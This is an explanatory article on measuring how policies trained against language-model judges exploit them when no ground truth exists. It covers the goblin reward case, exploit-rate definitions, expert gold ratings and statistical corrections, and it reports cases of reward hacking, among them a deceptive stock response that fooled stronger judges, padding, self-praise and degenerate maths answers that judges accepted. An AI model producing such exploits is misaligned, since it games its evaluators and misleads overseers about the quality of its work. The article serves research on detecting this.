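# Measuring exploitation of model judges when no ground truth is available

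## Model judges and the tasks they grade

Language models grade much of the work that other language models produce. A developer gives one model, the *judge*, a prompt and an answer and asks for a verdict. The model that wrote the answer is the *policy*. Developers use some verdicts only to rank finished models and feed others back into training as *reward*, the number that a training algorithm pushes the policy to raise. They use judges mainly where they lack *ground truth*, a check of whether an answer is good that does not depend on anyone's impression of it. Such tasks are common. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended work such as fiction, advice and explanation. But a policy can also raise its score by producing whatever the judge overrates. An *exploit* is an output, or a feature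 of an output, that earns score without the quality the score is meant to reward.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could pick for the model. OpenAI had trained its models for that personality with a reward for playful, nerdy style. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's staff checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming. The words became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time staff could identify the source, because the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

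Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained either word with outputs on the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the Nerdy reward scored the creature outputs higher. People use "exploit rate" for many different counts. This figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the bonus or the share of answers that received it. The habit also spread to samples without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion even though the reward applied only with that prompt. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

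OpenAI could measure this exploit with a text search because the exploit was a word. Its staff could find every use of "goblin" in a week of traffic and separate training outputs that mentioned creatures from those that didn't. Someone still had to read the results to learn that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Most exploitation of a judge's preferences leaves no mark that a text search can identify. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists some features that model judges are known to favor: length, agreement with the user, and claims that the answer is good. Length is easy to measure, but an answer may be long because it is thorough, and a search can't distinguish useful detail from padding. The same problem applies to a confident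 tone or a tidy structure, which good writers also use.

That overlap with good work may even help a policy find an exploit. Wang and colleagues trained a small policy on scores that included a bonus for one chosen feature. On an instruction-following dataset, the policy was exploiting a bonus for certain words by about step 116, and a bonus for self-praise only by about step 478. Early in training, before either exploit took hold, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, and self-praise clearly less often. Wang and colleagues saw exploitation in only six such runs, so this evidence is no more than suggestive.

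### How a score becomes a reward

The Nerdy reward came from what Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls a reward model. This is usually a network that developers train to output a single number. Other judges are general-purpose language models with grading instructions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use "LLM-judge" for both kinds in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and training works in much the same way with either.

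Their own set-up is a good one to follow through. The policy writes eight answers to the same prompt. The judge grades each from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues don't take the single grade the judge is most likely to give; they average over all the grades, weighted by the probability the judge puts on each, so a judge that is 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 yields a score of 7.4. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then compares each answer with its siblings:

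$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the judge's score for answer $i$, and $A_i$ is that answer's *advantage*. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It repeats this on new prompts for up to 1,200 steps in these experiments, and no step requires a person to read an answer.

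Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small bias in the judge into the whole training signal for a prompt. Suppose the eight answers are equally good, four of them mention a goblin, and the judge gives those four 6.1 and the rest 6.0. The mean is 6.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the goblin answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Nobody would notice that tenth of a point in a table of average scores. Some versions of the algorithm omit the division, so a small bias has only a small effect on any one prompt, though it can still add up over many.

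### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The 0-to-9 grade is the simplest form of judging. It takes one call to the judge per answer and gives a number that the algorithm can use directly. It is weakest at the top of the scale. If the judge gives full marks too freely, its grades no longer distinguish a good answer from a very good one, and the algorithm can't learn anything from eight equal scores.

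Developers can instead show the judge two answers and ask which is better. This often works when an absolute grade would be guesswork, for the same reason that a reader can prefer one story to another without being able to say whether either deserves a seven. To get a reward out of it, Motwani and colleagues pit every answer in the group against every other and use the share of contests it wins:

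$$R(o_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_{i \succ j}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and $y_{i \succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ and 0 if not. For eight answers that makes 28 pairs per prompt, and the number grows with the square of the group. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) therefore also tries a cheaper version, in which one answer picked at random serves as the opponent for all the rest. A win rate has a different defect too: it ranks the eight answers without showing whether any of them is good, which is the complaint in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026).

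Motwani and colleagues argue that comparisons are harder to exploit than grades because the opponents improve along with the policy. The argument has some merit, but improving opponents don't protect against a preference that the judge applies to every pair. If the judge prefers answers that mention goblins, an answer with one goblin beats an answer with none, and once all the answers have one, an answer with two wins.

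A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing and distinguish rubrics that grade a few broad dimensions, such as clarity or accuracy, from rubrics that break quality down into yes-or-no questions. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) contains a typical formula for turning yes-or-no verdicts into one score:

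$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Each $a_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. An answer that meets the first and third of three criteria with weights 3, 1 and 1 scores 4/5, or 0.8. Developers can also mix the forms, as Motwani and colleagues do by running their pairwise contests under one criterion at a time.

Rubrics make a verdict easier to inspect, and model developers use them in practice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a Chinese model family, reports using simple rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and rubric-guided data with a model judge for the rest. The judge is the same network as the policy. But a rubric only changes the question that the judge answers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* points out that judges often evaluate a response only by reading it. If a rubric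 includes "supports its claims with current evidence", a judge with no search tool will assess whether the evidence *looks* current.

### Where ground truth is missing, late or disputed

For a coding task, such as writing a function that sorts invoices by date, the developer writes tests and runs the program. Each test passes or fails regardless of how well the comments are written. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats this as a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a machine can check. Tests are imperfect, and Rogero rightly counts passing them as a proxy for working code, but the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

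For a research report such as a literature review, ground truth would include whether each claim is correct, whether each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, whether the review left out work that matters, and whether the gaps it identifies are real. Someone with enough time could check the citations, but nobody has an answer key for the rest. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the question of what makes a good structure for a field as an argument about what the field is.

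Zhao and colleagues recruited 105 annotators who had written AI papers, matched them to topics they knew, and collected about 3,000 blind comparisons of reviews by humans and by models. Off-the-shelf model judges ranked the systems differently from the experts, with a rank correlation of about 0.467 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). They did worst on structure and on suggestions for further research, the parts with no answer key. The experts' instructions included a warning against giving too much weight to surface fluency, so this risk is not limited to models.

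Ground truth for a short story would have to be something like the considered verdict of good readers, and good readers disagree. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of this disagreement. In a 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts applied pass-or-fail tests of craft to 48 stories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement ranged from about 0.27 for coherence to 0.66 for theme. Experts also disagree about expository writing. In another study from the same collection, seven expert raters of argument quality reached at most 0.22 on a similar scale.

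A model judge can favor machine-written text where human readers see little difference. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) gave human readers and a model judge 100 stories by people and 100 by language models, without indicating who had written which. The readers rated the two sets about the same on most of eleven qualities. On novelty, the judge scored the machine stories 0.70 points higher than the human ones, while the readers scored them 0.15 points higher, a difference that could easily be noise. The creativity scores are weaker evidence. The judge gave every machine story full marks, but it also gave the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5, so the gap was about as small as the readers'.

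*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (The Star, 2026) describes a cruder demonstration by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich. He gave GPT models increasingly strange variations on three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain, and the models gave high marks for literary quality to strings of portentous near-nonsense. The work has not been peer reviewed, but few readers would defend those sentences, so this is one of the rare cases in fiction where the judge is fairly clearly wrong.

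Financial advice has a ground truth, but it comes too late to use. Suppose a forty-year-old woman asks whether to pay off her mortgage early or invest the money for retirement. The advice is good if it leaves her better off than the alternative would have. We would have to wait twenty-five years to see her result, and we could never observe the result of the choice she didn't make. A single outcome is also a poor guide to the quality of the advice, since sound advice can lose money in a bad decade and a reckless tip can make money.

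Today, a judge can check whether an answer conforms to professional norms, and Chen and colleagues describe rubrics with criteria from sources such as financial guidelines. These checks are useful, but an answer can mention fees, diversification and the client's appetite for risk, meet every criterion, and still lead the client to the worse choice.

### A rising score

Wang and colleagues write the problem down as an equation. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a rubric $\mathcal{R}$, they model the judge's score as

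$$J(x, y, \mathcal{R}) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is whatever the judge's biases add, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training pushes up the left-hand side. Outside of special experiments nobody observes the terms on the right separately, so a climbing reward curve is compatible with a policy that has learned to write and with one that has learned to please.

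Motwani and colleagues trained a policy against a fixed rubric. Its reward rose almost to the maximum, but in separate tests on fiction, its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. This suggests that the policy was exploiting the judge. However, another model, GPT-5.2, picked the winners in those tests, so the evidence of exploitation depends on the reliability of a second model judge.

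Liu and colleagues trained policies with small judges and tracked how a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the results. With judges that graded straight away, the training score rose while the stronger model's score eventually fell, which gave a visible warning. With judges that reasoned before grading, the stronger model's scores rose too. The outputs showed that these policies had learned a deceptive stock response that also fooled the stronger model. One of the policies, a small Llama model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, where a different model was the judge. The writing had not improved, so higher scores, even from several judges, can't show whether a policy is doing better work or has only become more persuasive.

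## What an exploit rate counts

A judge passes some bad answers by accident. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that ordinary sampling randomness flipped 8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. Errors like these don't favour any particular kind of answer, and a developer can remove most of them by asking the judge several times and averaging the results.

A bias is an error that recurs whenever an answer has a certain feature. Xu and colleagues also gave the judge pairs of answers with equal content, one terse and one more elaborate. It chose the elaborate answer every time, so asking it again wouldn't correct the error. But no policy had trained against this judge, so the bias caused errors only on answers that happened to be elaborate.

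Exploitation begins when optimisation moves the outputs towards the judge's errors. If a developer rewarded a policy with this judge's verdicts, elaborate answers would get higher rewards and become more common. The share of wrong verdicts would then rise, even though the judge would treat any given answer as before. An error rate measured once, on one set of outputs, can't show this rise. An *exploit rate* is the frequency of exploits, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted, over which outputs and against what baseline.

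### Why scores can't separate quality from bias

In the equation from Wang and colleagues, the noise term covers accidental errors and the bias term covers lasting preferences. Exploitation is growth in the average bias term as training proceeds. Averaging many scores removes the noise but leaves the sum of true quality and bias, which collecting more scores cannot separate.

Xu and colleagues prove this for judges that compare two answers. Leaving aside the order of the answers, they model the probability that the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

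$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is a feature such as length, $c$ is the strength of the judge's taste for that feature, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns a difference into a probability. Now add $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. The two changes cancel, and every probability stays the same.

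Suppose a judge acts as if a long report deserves 7 and a short one 6. The long report may be one point better, the two may be equally good with the judge adding one point for length, or the long one may be one point worse with the judge adding two. The judge's verdicts would be the same in each case. More data doesn't help. When Xu and colleagues used 26 times as many comparisons, the evidence about $c$ was still zero to four decimal places. They acknowledge that this is an old problem in the statistics of testing. Anyone who corrects a judge for length from its verdicts alone therefore assumes that good answers are, on average, no longer than bad ones.

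To get any further, a developer needs something besides the judge's verdicts. Bias towards whichever answer comes first is easy to test, because the developer can swap the order. To test for length bias, the developer can write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions. If the versions are equally good, the verdict depends on the length bias, but someone still has to confirm that they are. For biases that can't be tested in these ways, the developer needs trusted ratings of at least some outputs.

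### The gap between judge and reference

Suppose the developer has a *reference*, meaning anything that stands in for ground truth, such as a group of experts, and suppose for now that it is always right. Let $q$ be the share of outputs that are good. The *false-positive rate*, FPR, is the share of bad outputs that the judge passes, and the false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of good outputs that it fails. The judge's pass rate is then

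$$p = q\,(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - q)\,\text{FPR}$$

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, subtracts the true share $q$ to get the judge–reference gap:

$$\text{gap} = p - q = (1 - q)\,\text{FPR} - q\,\text{FNR}$$

The first term counts the bad outputs that pass and the second counts the good outputs that fail, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The gap can't exceed $1 - q$, the share of bad outputs, because FPR is at most 1 and FNR is at least 0. Zhou trained policies on a judge's verdicts about school arithmetic. One policy began with 21% of its answers right, and its final gap was 0.735 against a ceiling of 0.791. Another began with 84% right, and its final gap was 0.086 against a ceiling of 0.164. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a judge is hard to fool. If 95% of a policy's outputs are good, a judge that passes everything has a gap of only five points.

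The gap can also change while the judge's error rates stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. By the formula, this judge overstates the accuracy of a policy by 22 points if the policy is right 20% of the time. The gap is zero for a policy that is right 75% of the time, and at 90% the judge understates accuracy by 6 points. A policy that simply got worse, without exploiting the judge, would therefore produce a growing gap.

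### Six rates from the same 1,000 reports

Take 1,000 research reports from a trained policy. Experts rate 700 of them good and 300 bad, and the judge's verdicts fall as follows.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reports | 675 | 25 | 700 |
| Bad reports | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Before training, the same judge passed 30% of the policy's bad reports. An auditor reads the 225 bad reports that now pass and finds a trick she can name in 40 of them, such as a paragraph praising the report's own rigour. A developer could publish any of six different numbers as the exploit rate.

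| Rate | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 / 1,000 | How often does a trick we can name get a bad report through? |
| 13.5% | (225 − 90) / 1,000 | How many more bad reports pass than the judge's old error rate would predict? |
| 20% | (900 − 700) / 1,000 | By how much does the pass rate overstate the share of good reports? |
| 22.5% | 225 / 1,000 | How often does the policy write a bad report that passes? |
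| 25% | 225 / 900 | If a report passed, how likely is it to be bad? |
| 75% | 225 / 300 | If a report is bad, how likely is it to pass? |

The 4% covers only tricks that somebody has recognised, so the true frequency may be much higher. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) use a strict version of this count in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small policy on maths problems and looked for 14 known patterns, such as an answer that is only a curly bracket or only the words "Thought process:". An output counts if it fits a pattern, it is wrong according to a hidden answer key, and the judge accepts it. To exclude errors the judge made from the start, they report exploitation only if a pattern's rate is at least five percentage points above its starting value in two successive checks.

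The 13.5% is similarly adjusted for old errors, but it covers all bad reports that pass. At the old rate, 90 of the 300 would have passed anyway, which leaves 135 to explain. I would not call this the true exploit rate, because better policies also make subtler mistakes, which may account for some of the 135.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that when strong models go wrong, they tend to carry an early mistake through a consistent, tidy solution that judges accept. Weak models contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to catch. This difference could explain some of the rise from 30% to 75% without any influence from the judge's preferences. The measured rate also depends on whose mistakes the developer uses. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false-positive rate as a property of each flawed output and not of the judge alone, so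 a stock set of bad reports by other writers could give a very inaccurate rate.

The 135 also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose only 500 of 1,000 reports were good before training. The judge would have passed 150 of the 500 bad ones, so the number of bad reports that pass has risen by 75, not 135. The policy now writes fewer bad reports but gets a larger share of them past the judge. The 75 is more useful to someone worried about bad reports in circulation, while the 135 better shows how training has affected the judge's reliability.

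The remaining four rates need no baseline, so they can't show that training caused anything. The 20% gap is the right correction for a published pass rate, but good reports that wrongly fail can offset bad reports that wrongly pass. If the judge had failed 250 good reports instead of 25, the gap would be −2.5%, and the same 225 bad reports would still pass. A company that publishes whatever passes should care about the 25%, because that is the share of its published reports that would be bad. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also divides by passes, but it counts newly credited rubric criteria rather than whole outputs. The 75% is the right figure for comparing two judges on the same bad reports.

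### Cases that test the definition

**A policy that also improves**

Formal definitions usually describe a whole policy. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as optimisation of an imperfect proxy that leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds that the proxy has to be a reasonable one. If a developer rewarded the exact opposite of quality, quality would fall, but few people would call that hacking. The definition also needs a threshold for "poor", and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) requires the optimised policy to do worse on the true reward than a baseline policy. Wang and colleagues likewise require that true quality doesn't rise while the bias term grows.

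Under such a test, a policy that went from 500 good reports to 700 doesn't count as hacking, even if the judge now passes 75% of its bad reports instead of 30%. That seems too lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues observe that real improvement and exploitation occur together, and counting individual outputs can capture both.

Suppose a policy learns to write longer reports that cover more of the literature, and the judge raises its scores by more than the improvement deserves. Because the reports are good, they don't appear in any count of bad reports that pass, and the excess shows up only in a comparison of average scores. If the definition is applied to individual features of the reports, the extra coverage deserves credit, while any padding around it is an exploit.

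*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on both padding and useful length. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but supposedly no better. In another 25, the shorter answer was a copy of the longer one with content cut off. Llama 3.3-70B favoured the padded answers by 44 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the short ones by 12. All five judges chose the complete answer over the cut-off copy at least 88% of the time. So a judge can recognise useful length and still favour padding. The sizes need some caution, because Soumik elsewhere describes the same results as a preference for concise answers in every model, which these figures contradict.

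The effect of correcting for length also depends on the task. On one set of deliberately misleading pairs, Xu and colleagues' judge chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while human labellers chose it only 13% of the time. Using the human labels to fit a correction for length and format raised the judge's agreement with those labels from 58% to 86%. On a set of machine-written summaries, people rated longer summaries higher, and a correction for length cut the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

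**Some of the judge's verdicts may be defensible.** Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, note that people can reasonably disagree about how an answer's length affects its helpfulness. They propose asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable instead of choosing one. If the experts in the running example would accept either verdict on 60 of the 225 bad reports that pass, a strict count excludes those 60, leaving 165, and the exploit rate falls from 22.5% to 16.5%.

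A preference that many readers share is harder to classify. Soumik compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code that produces headings and bullet points. On 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. Soumik takes this as proof of bias, and it may well be, but a judge that always sided with a slim majority of readers would also choose markdown every time. Before counting bullet points as an exploit, the developer has to decide whether the judge should follow the majority or allow for the readers who prefer prose.

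**The definition of an exploit doesn't require the model to intend it.** Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then used the same model as the judge, with no training. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the pass rate on hidden tests. When the judge picked the program it judged best of the 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The model had written every program before selection began, so it can't have aimed at the judge, and selection alone favoured programs that the judge wrongly passed.

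The optimiser can also be a separate program. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser rewrote another model's prompt so that every explanation opened with a block of terms the judge tended to reward. The block added no meaning but raised the score, and the answering model was only following its prompt.

Lyu and colleagues could predict which exploit would come first, without reference to the policy's goals, by multiplying the rate at which the policy produced a pattern by the rate at which the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and gets past the judge half the time earns about five rewards per step. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and each time the pattern with the highest product took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six of those 12. The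 policy almost never produced these patterns unprompted, so Lyu and colleagues had put them into its earlier training data. Their result therefore explains which pattern grows under a judge's rewards, but not how a policy acquires it.

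## Held-out expert ratings

The table of 1,000 reports requires an expert rating for every report, which few developers can afford for each new version of a policy. A few hundred *gold ratings*, which are expert ratings kept out of training and used as the reference, are enough to estimate the same rates. But they have to cover the right outputs and come from experts who are hard to fool.

### Drawing the sample

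The developer gives experts a random sample of the current policy's outputs without the judge's scores, since an expert who sees that a report got full marks may look harder for its merits. She can also mix in outputs from before training, without telling the experts which are which, so that the same experts rate the baseline too.

Suppose the experts rate 200 of the 1,000 reports, and the sample happens to have the same proportions as the whole set. The judge passed 180 of the 200. The experts rate 45 of those 180 bad, and they rate 5 of the 20 failed reports good. To get the judge–reference gap, score each report +1 if only the judge passed it, −1 if only the experts did, and 0 if they agree. The average is (45 − 5)/200, or 20 points. The variance of these scores is 0.21, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

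$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.21/200} = 0.20 \pm 0.06$$

Of the 180 passed reports, 45 are bad, or 25% ± 6 points. The sample contains only 60 bad reports, so the false-positive rate of 45/60, or 75%, has a wider margin of ± 11 points. Halving either margin takes four times as many ratings.

The margins assume that the reports are independent, but reports on the same topic usually aren't. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 40 software repositories with ten tasks each. In 18.8% of runs, an analysis that treated the tasks as independent found a difference that didn't exist. Grouping the tasks by repository cut this to 3.5%. For research reports, the simplest protection is to sample one report per topic.

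Checking the result after every new rating also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. They offer a wider interval that remains valid however often the result is checked, but only if the policy doesn't change while ratings are being collected. So a developer tracking exploitation through training needs a fresh sample at each checkpoint. She can sample some outputs more heavily, such as those with high scores, if she records each output's chance of selection and weights the ratings to correct for it.

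The ratings also must not be used to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a developer who adjusted a judge of code quality until its scores exactly matched those of human engineers on 80% of 15 software directories. On the full set of 54, the judge matched 51.9% of the labels. If the 54 include the original 15, it matched only about 41% of the other 39. The labels for those 39 came from a model tuned to imitate the engineers, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, the 80% would have been a poor estimate of the judge's performance on new work.

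### Correcting the pass rate with old error rates

A judge can score 100,000 reports for less than it costs to have experts read 200, so developers would like to let the judge do most of the work and use the experts to correct it. The oldest method comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs the false-positive rate and the *true-positive rate*, TPR, which is the share of good outputs that the judge passes. With TPR in place of 1 − FNR, the earlier formula for the pass rate $p$ can be solved for $q$, the share of good outputs:

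$$q = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the developer measured the judge before training and found a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30. At that point, 500 of every 1,000 reports were good, and the judge passed 62.5% of all reports. The correction gives (0.625 − 0.30)/0.65, or 50%, which matches the true share of good reports.

After training, the judge passes 90% of the reports. With the same two error rates, the correction gives (0.90 − 0.30)/0.65, or 92%, when 70% of the reports are good. If the old rates came from 100 good and 100 bad reports, the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval of 92% ± 6 points, which excludes the true value. The formula accounts for sampling error in the old rates, but not for changes in the rates since they were measured.

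A fresh sample quickly reveals the mistake. If 92% of the reports were good and the judge still passed 30% of the bad ones, about 5 of the 180 passed reports in the sample would be bad, but the experts find 45. Even 20 passed reports would probably have been enough to reveal the mistake, since the old rates imply fewer than one bad report among them and the true rate implies five.

Ameur and colleagues derive the size of this error for the general case. They consider a judge whose error rates someone has measured on one set of agents and then applied to another agent. In the notation used here, the corrected figure is too high by

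$$\frac{q\,(\text{TPR}_{\text{new}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{old}}) + (1 - q)(\text{FPR}_{\text{new}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{old}})}{\text{TPR}_{\text{old}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{old}}}$$

For the trained policy this is (0.7 × 0.014 + 0.3 × 0.45)/0.65, or 22 points, nearly all from the rise in the false-positive rate.

In their explanation, the judge's accuracy depends on features of the work, such as its length or how it went wrong, and different agents produce different work. Error rates measured on one agent therefore can't in general be carried over to another, even if the judge treats no agent unfairly. Training in effect turns a policy into another agent, and this is a particularly bad case because training pushes the policy's outputs towards whatever the judge overrates.

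Ameur and colleagues tested the correction on four partly synthetic agents and gave it the exact average error rates from the calibration data. The corrected success rates were still off by as much as 24.5 points, and none of 250 runs put the four agents in the right order. When experts labelled a random sample of each agent's own work, each agent's average score over the runs was off by at most 0.3 points, although a single estimate still missed by about 2 points. They still have to repeat this with real agents and live judges, but the formula doesn't depend on the simulation.

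Ameur and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded web-browsing tasks with expert labels. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the recordings, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. They didn't rerun this analysis and don't claim that length caused the drop. If the pattern holds, correcting with old error rates would give an agent that works in longer sequences too low a score, which could also hide an improvement.

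Estimating separate error rates for different kinds of output can help, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of this for judges whose accuracy is uneven. But every category needs its own expert labels. When Ameur and colleagues sorted outputs into 48 categories by length, task type and tool use, 600 labels adequately covered only 21% of the new agent's work. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when experts labelled a random 12% of the new agent's outputs. They don't report how many labels that 12% came to, so the comparison doesn't show which method needs fewer labels.

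If the developer keeps the formula and measures the error rates again, the estimate is less precise than one from the experts' ratings alone. The 200 fresh ratings give a TPR of 0.964 and an FPR of 0.75, and with these rates the correction returns the right answer, 70%. But the formula divides by the difference between the two rates, which has shrunk from 0.65 to 0.21, so it now magnifies every sampling error almost fivefold. By the same variance formula, the margin is 18 points, even with an unlimited number of judge scores. The experts' ratings alone give 70% ± 6.

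### Prediction-powered inference

A better way to combine the two sources is *prediction-powered inference*. It takes the judge's average over a large set of outputs and subtracts the gap that the experts find in a small one:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (v_j - e_j)$$

Here $v$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $e$ is the expert's. The first sum runs over $N$ outputs that only the judge has scored, and the second over $n$ outputs that both have scored. In the running example, this gives 0.90 − 0.20, or 70%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size. The estimate doesn't require a model of the judge's errors, but both sets of outputs have to come from the policy under test.

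*How to Correctly Report* presents the older error-rate correction as the safer choice when the rated outputs and the new ones differ. This is true when the share of good reports changes but the judge's error rates do not. If training had raised that share from 50% to 70% without changing the error rates, the judge would have passed 75.5% of reports. The older correction would have given the correct 70%, while prediction-powered inference with the old ratings would have given 63%. When training also raises the false-positive rate, as in the running example, both methods give wrong estimates with old ratings, 92% for the error-rate correction and 77.5% for prediction-powered inference.

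With fresh ratings the method is safe, but it may save few expert ratings. When $N$ is very large, the variance of its estimate is the variance of $v - e$ divided by $n$, which is 0.21/200 in the running example. Using the experts' ratings alone gives the same variance, 0.7 × 0.3/200, so the judge's scores don't make the estimate more precise.

An improved version weights the judge's scores by how closely they follow the experts'. The best weight here is one half, which narrows the margin from 6.4 points to 6.0, the same as having the experts rate 224 reports instead of 200. Before training, this method would have made the 200 ratings as precise as about 364. Exploitation therefore reduces the work the judge can save the experts, just when the developer most needs to measure exploitation.

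### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general limit on this saving. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth, judge scores can multiply the value of each expert label by at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

This holds for every unbiased method that uses a plain random sample and treats the outputs as interchangeable, however many judge scores it has. Dorner and colleagues then show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge is no more capable than the policy, in the sense that its verdicts are right no more often than the policy's outputs are good. The factor is then at most two, so the developer still needs at least half as many expert labels as she would without a judge.

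If a policy gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, a judge with the same accuracy makes 100 mistakes. Its verdicts are most useful if it fails all 100 bad answers and wrongly fails 100 good ones. Every passed answer is then good, but a failed answer is as likely to be good as bad. Without the verdicts, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With them, only the 200 failed answers are uncertain, so the variance falls by 44% to 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. Each expert label is therefore as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the verdicts. For a policy that is right 99% of the time, the figure is 1.98, and it stays below two however accurate the policy becomes.

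At the other extreme, a judge that passes every answer also makes 100 mistakes and is 90% accurate, but its verdicts carry no information. So high agreement with experts is a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save. It is also a poor guide to which policy is better, because Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of $r$ can overstate or understate a policy's score by $1 - r$. For a judge with 85% agreement, about the level they quote for MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the ranking of two policies is safe only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

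The savings in the experiments were often well below a factor of two. They clearly exceeded that only when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. Those models are old now, but the proof doesn't depend on the model generation, because a new judge also has to assess new policies.

The limit is higher when the judge is more accurate than the policy, which is common when a developer trains a small model with a large one as its judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could in principle make each label worth four. The judge in the running example is right about 750 of the 1,000 reports, compared with the policy's 700, so its limit is 2.4. The actual factor is only 1.12 because most of the judge's mistakes are passing bad reports.

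### Questions the judge can't answer

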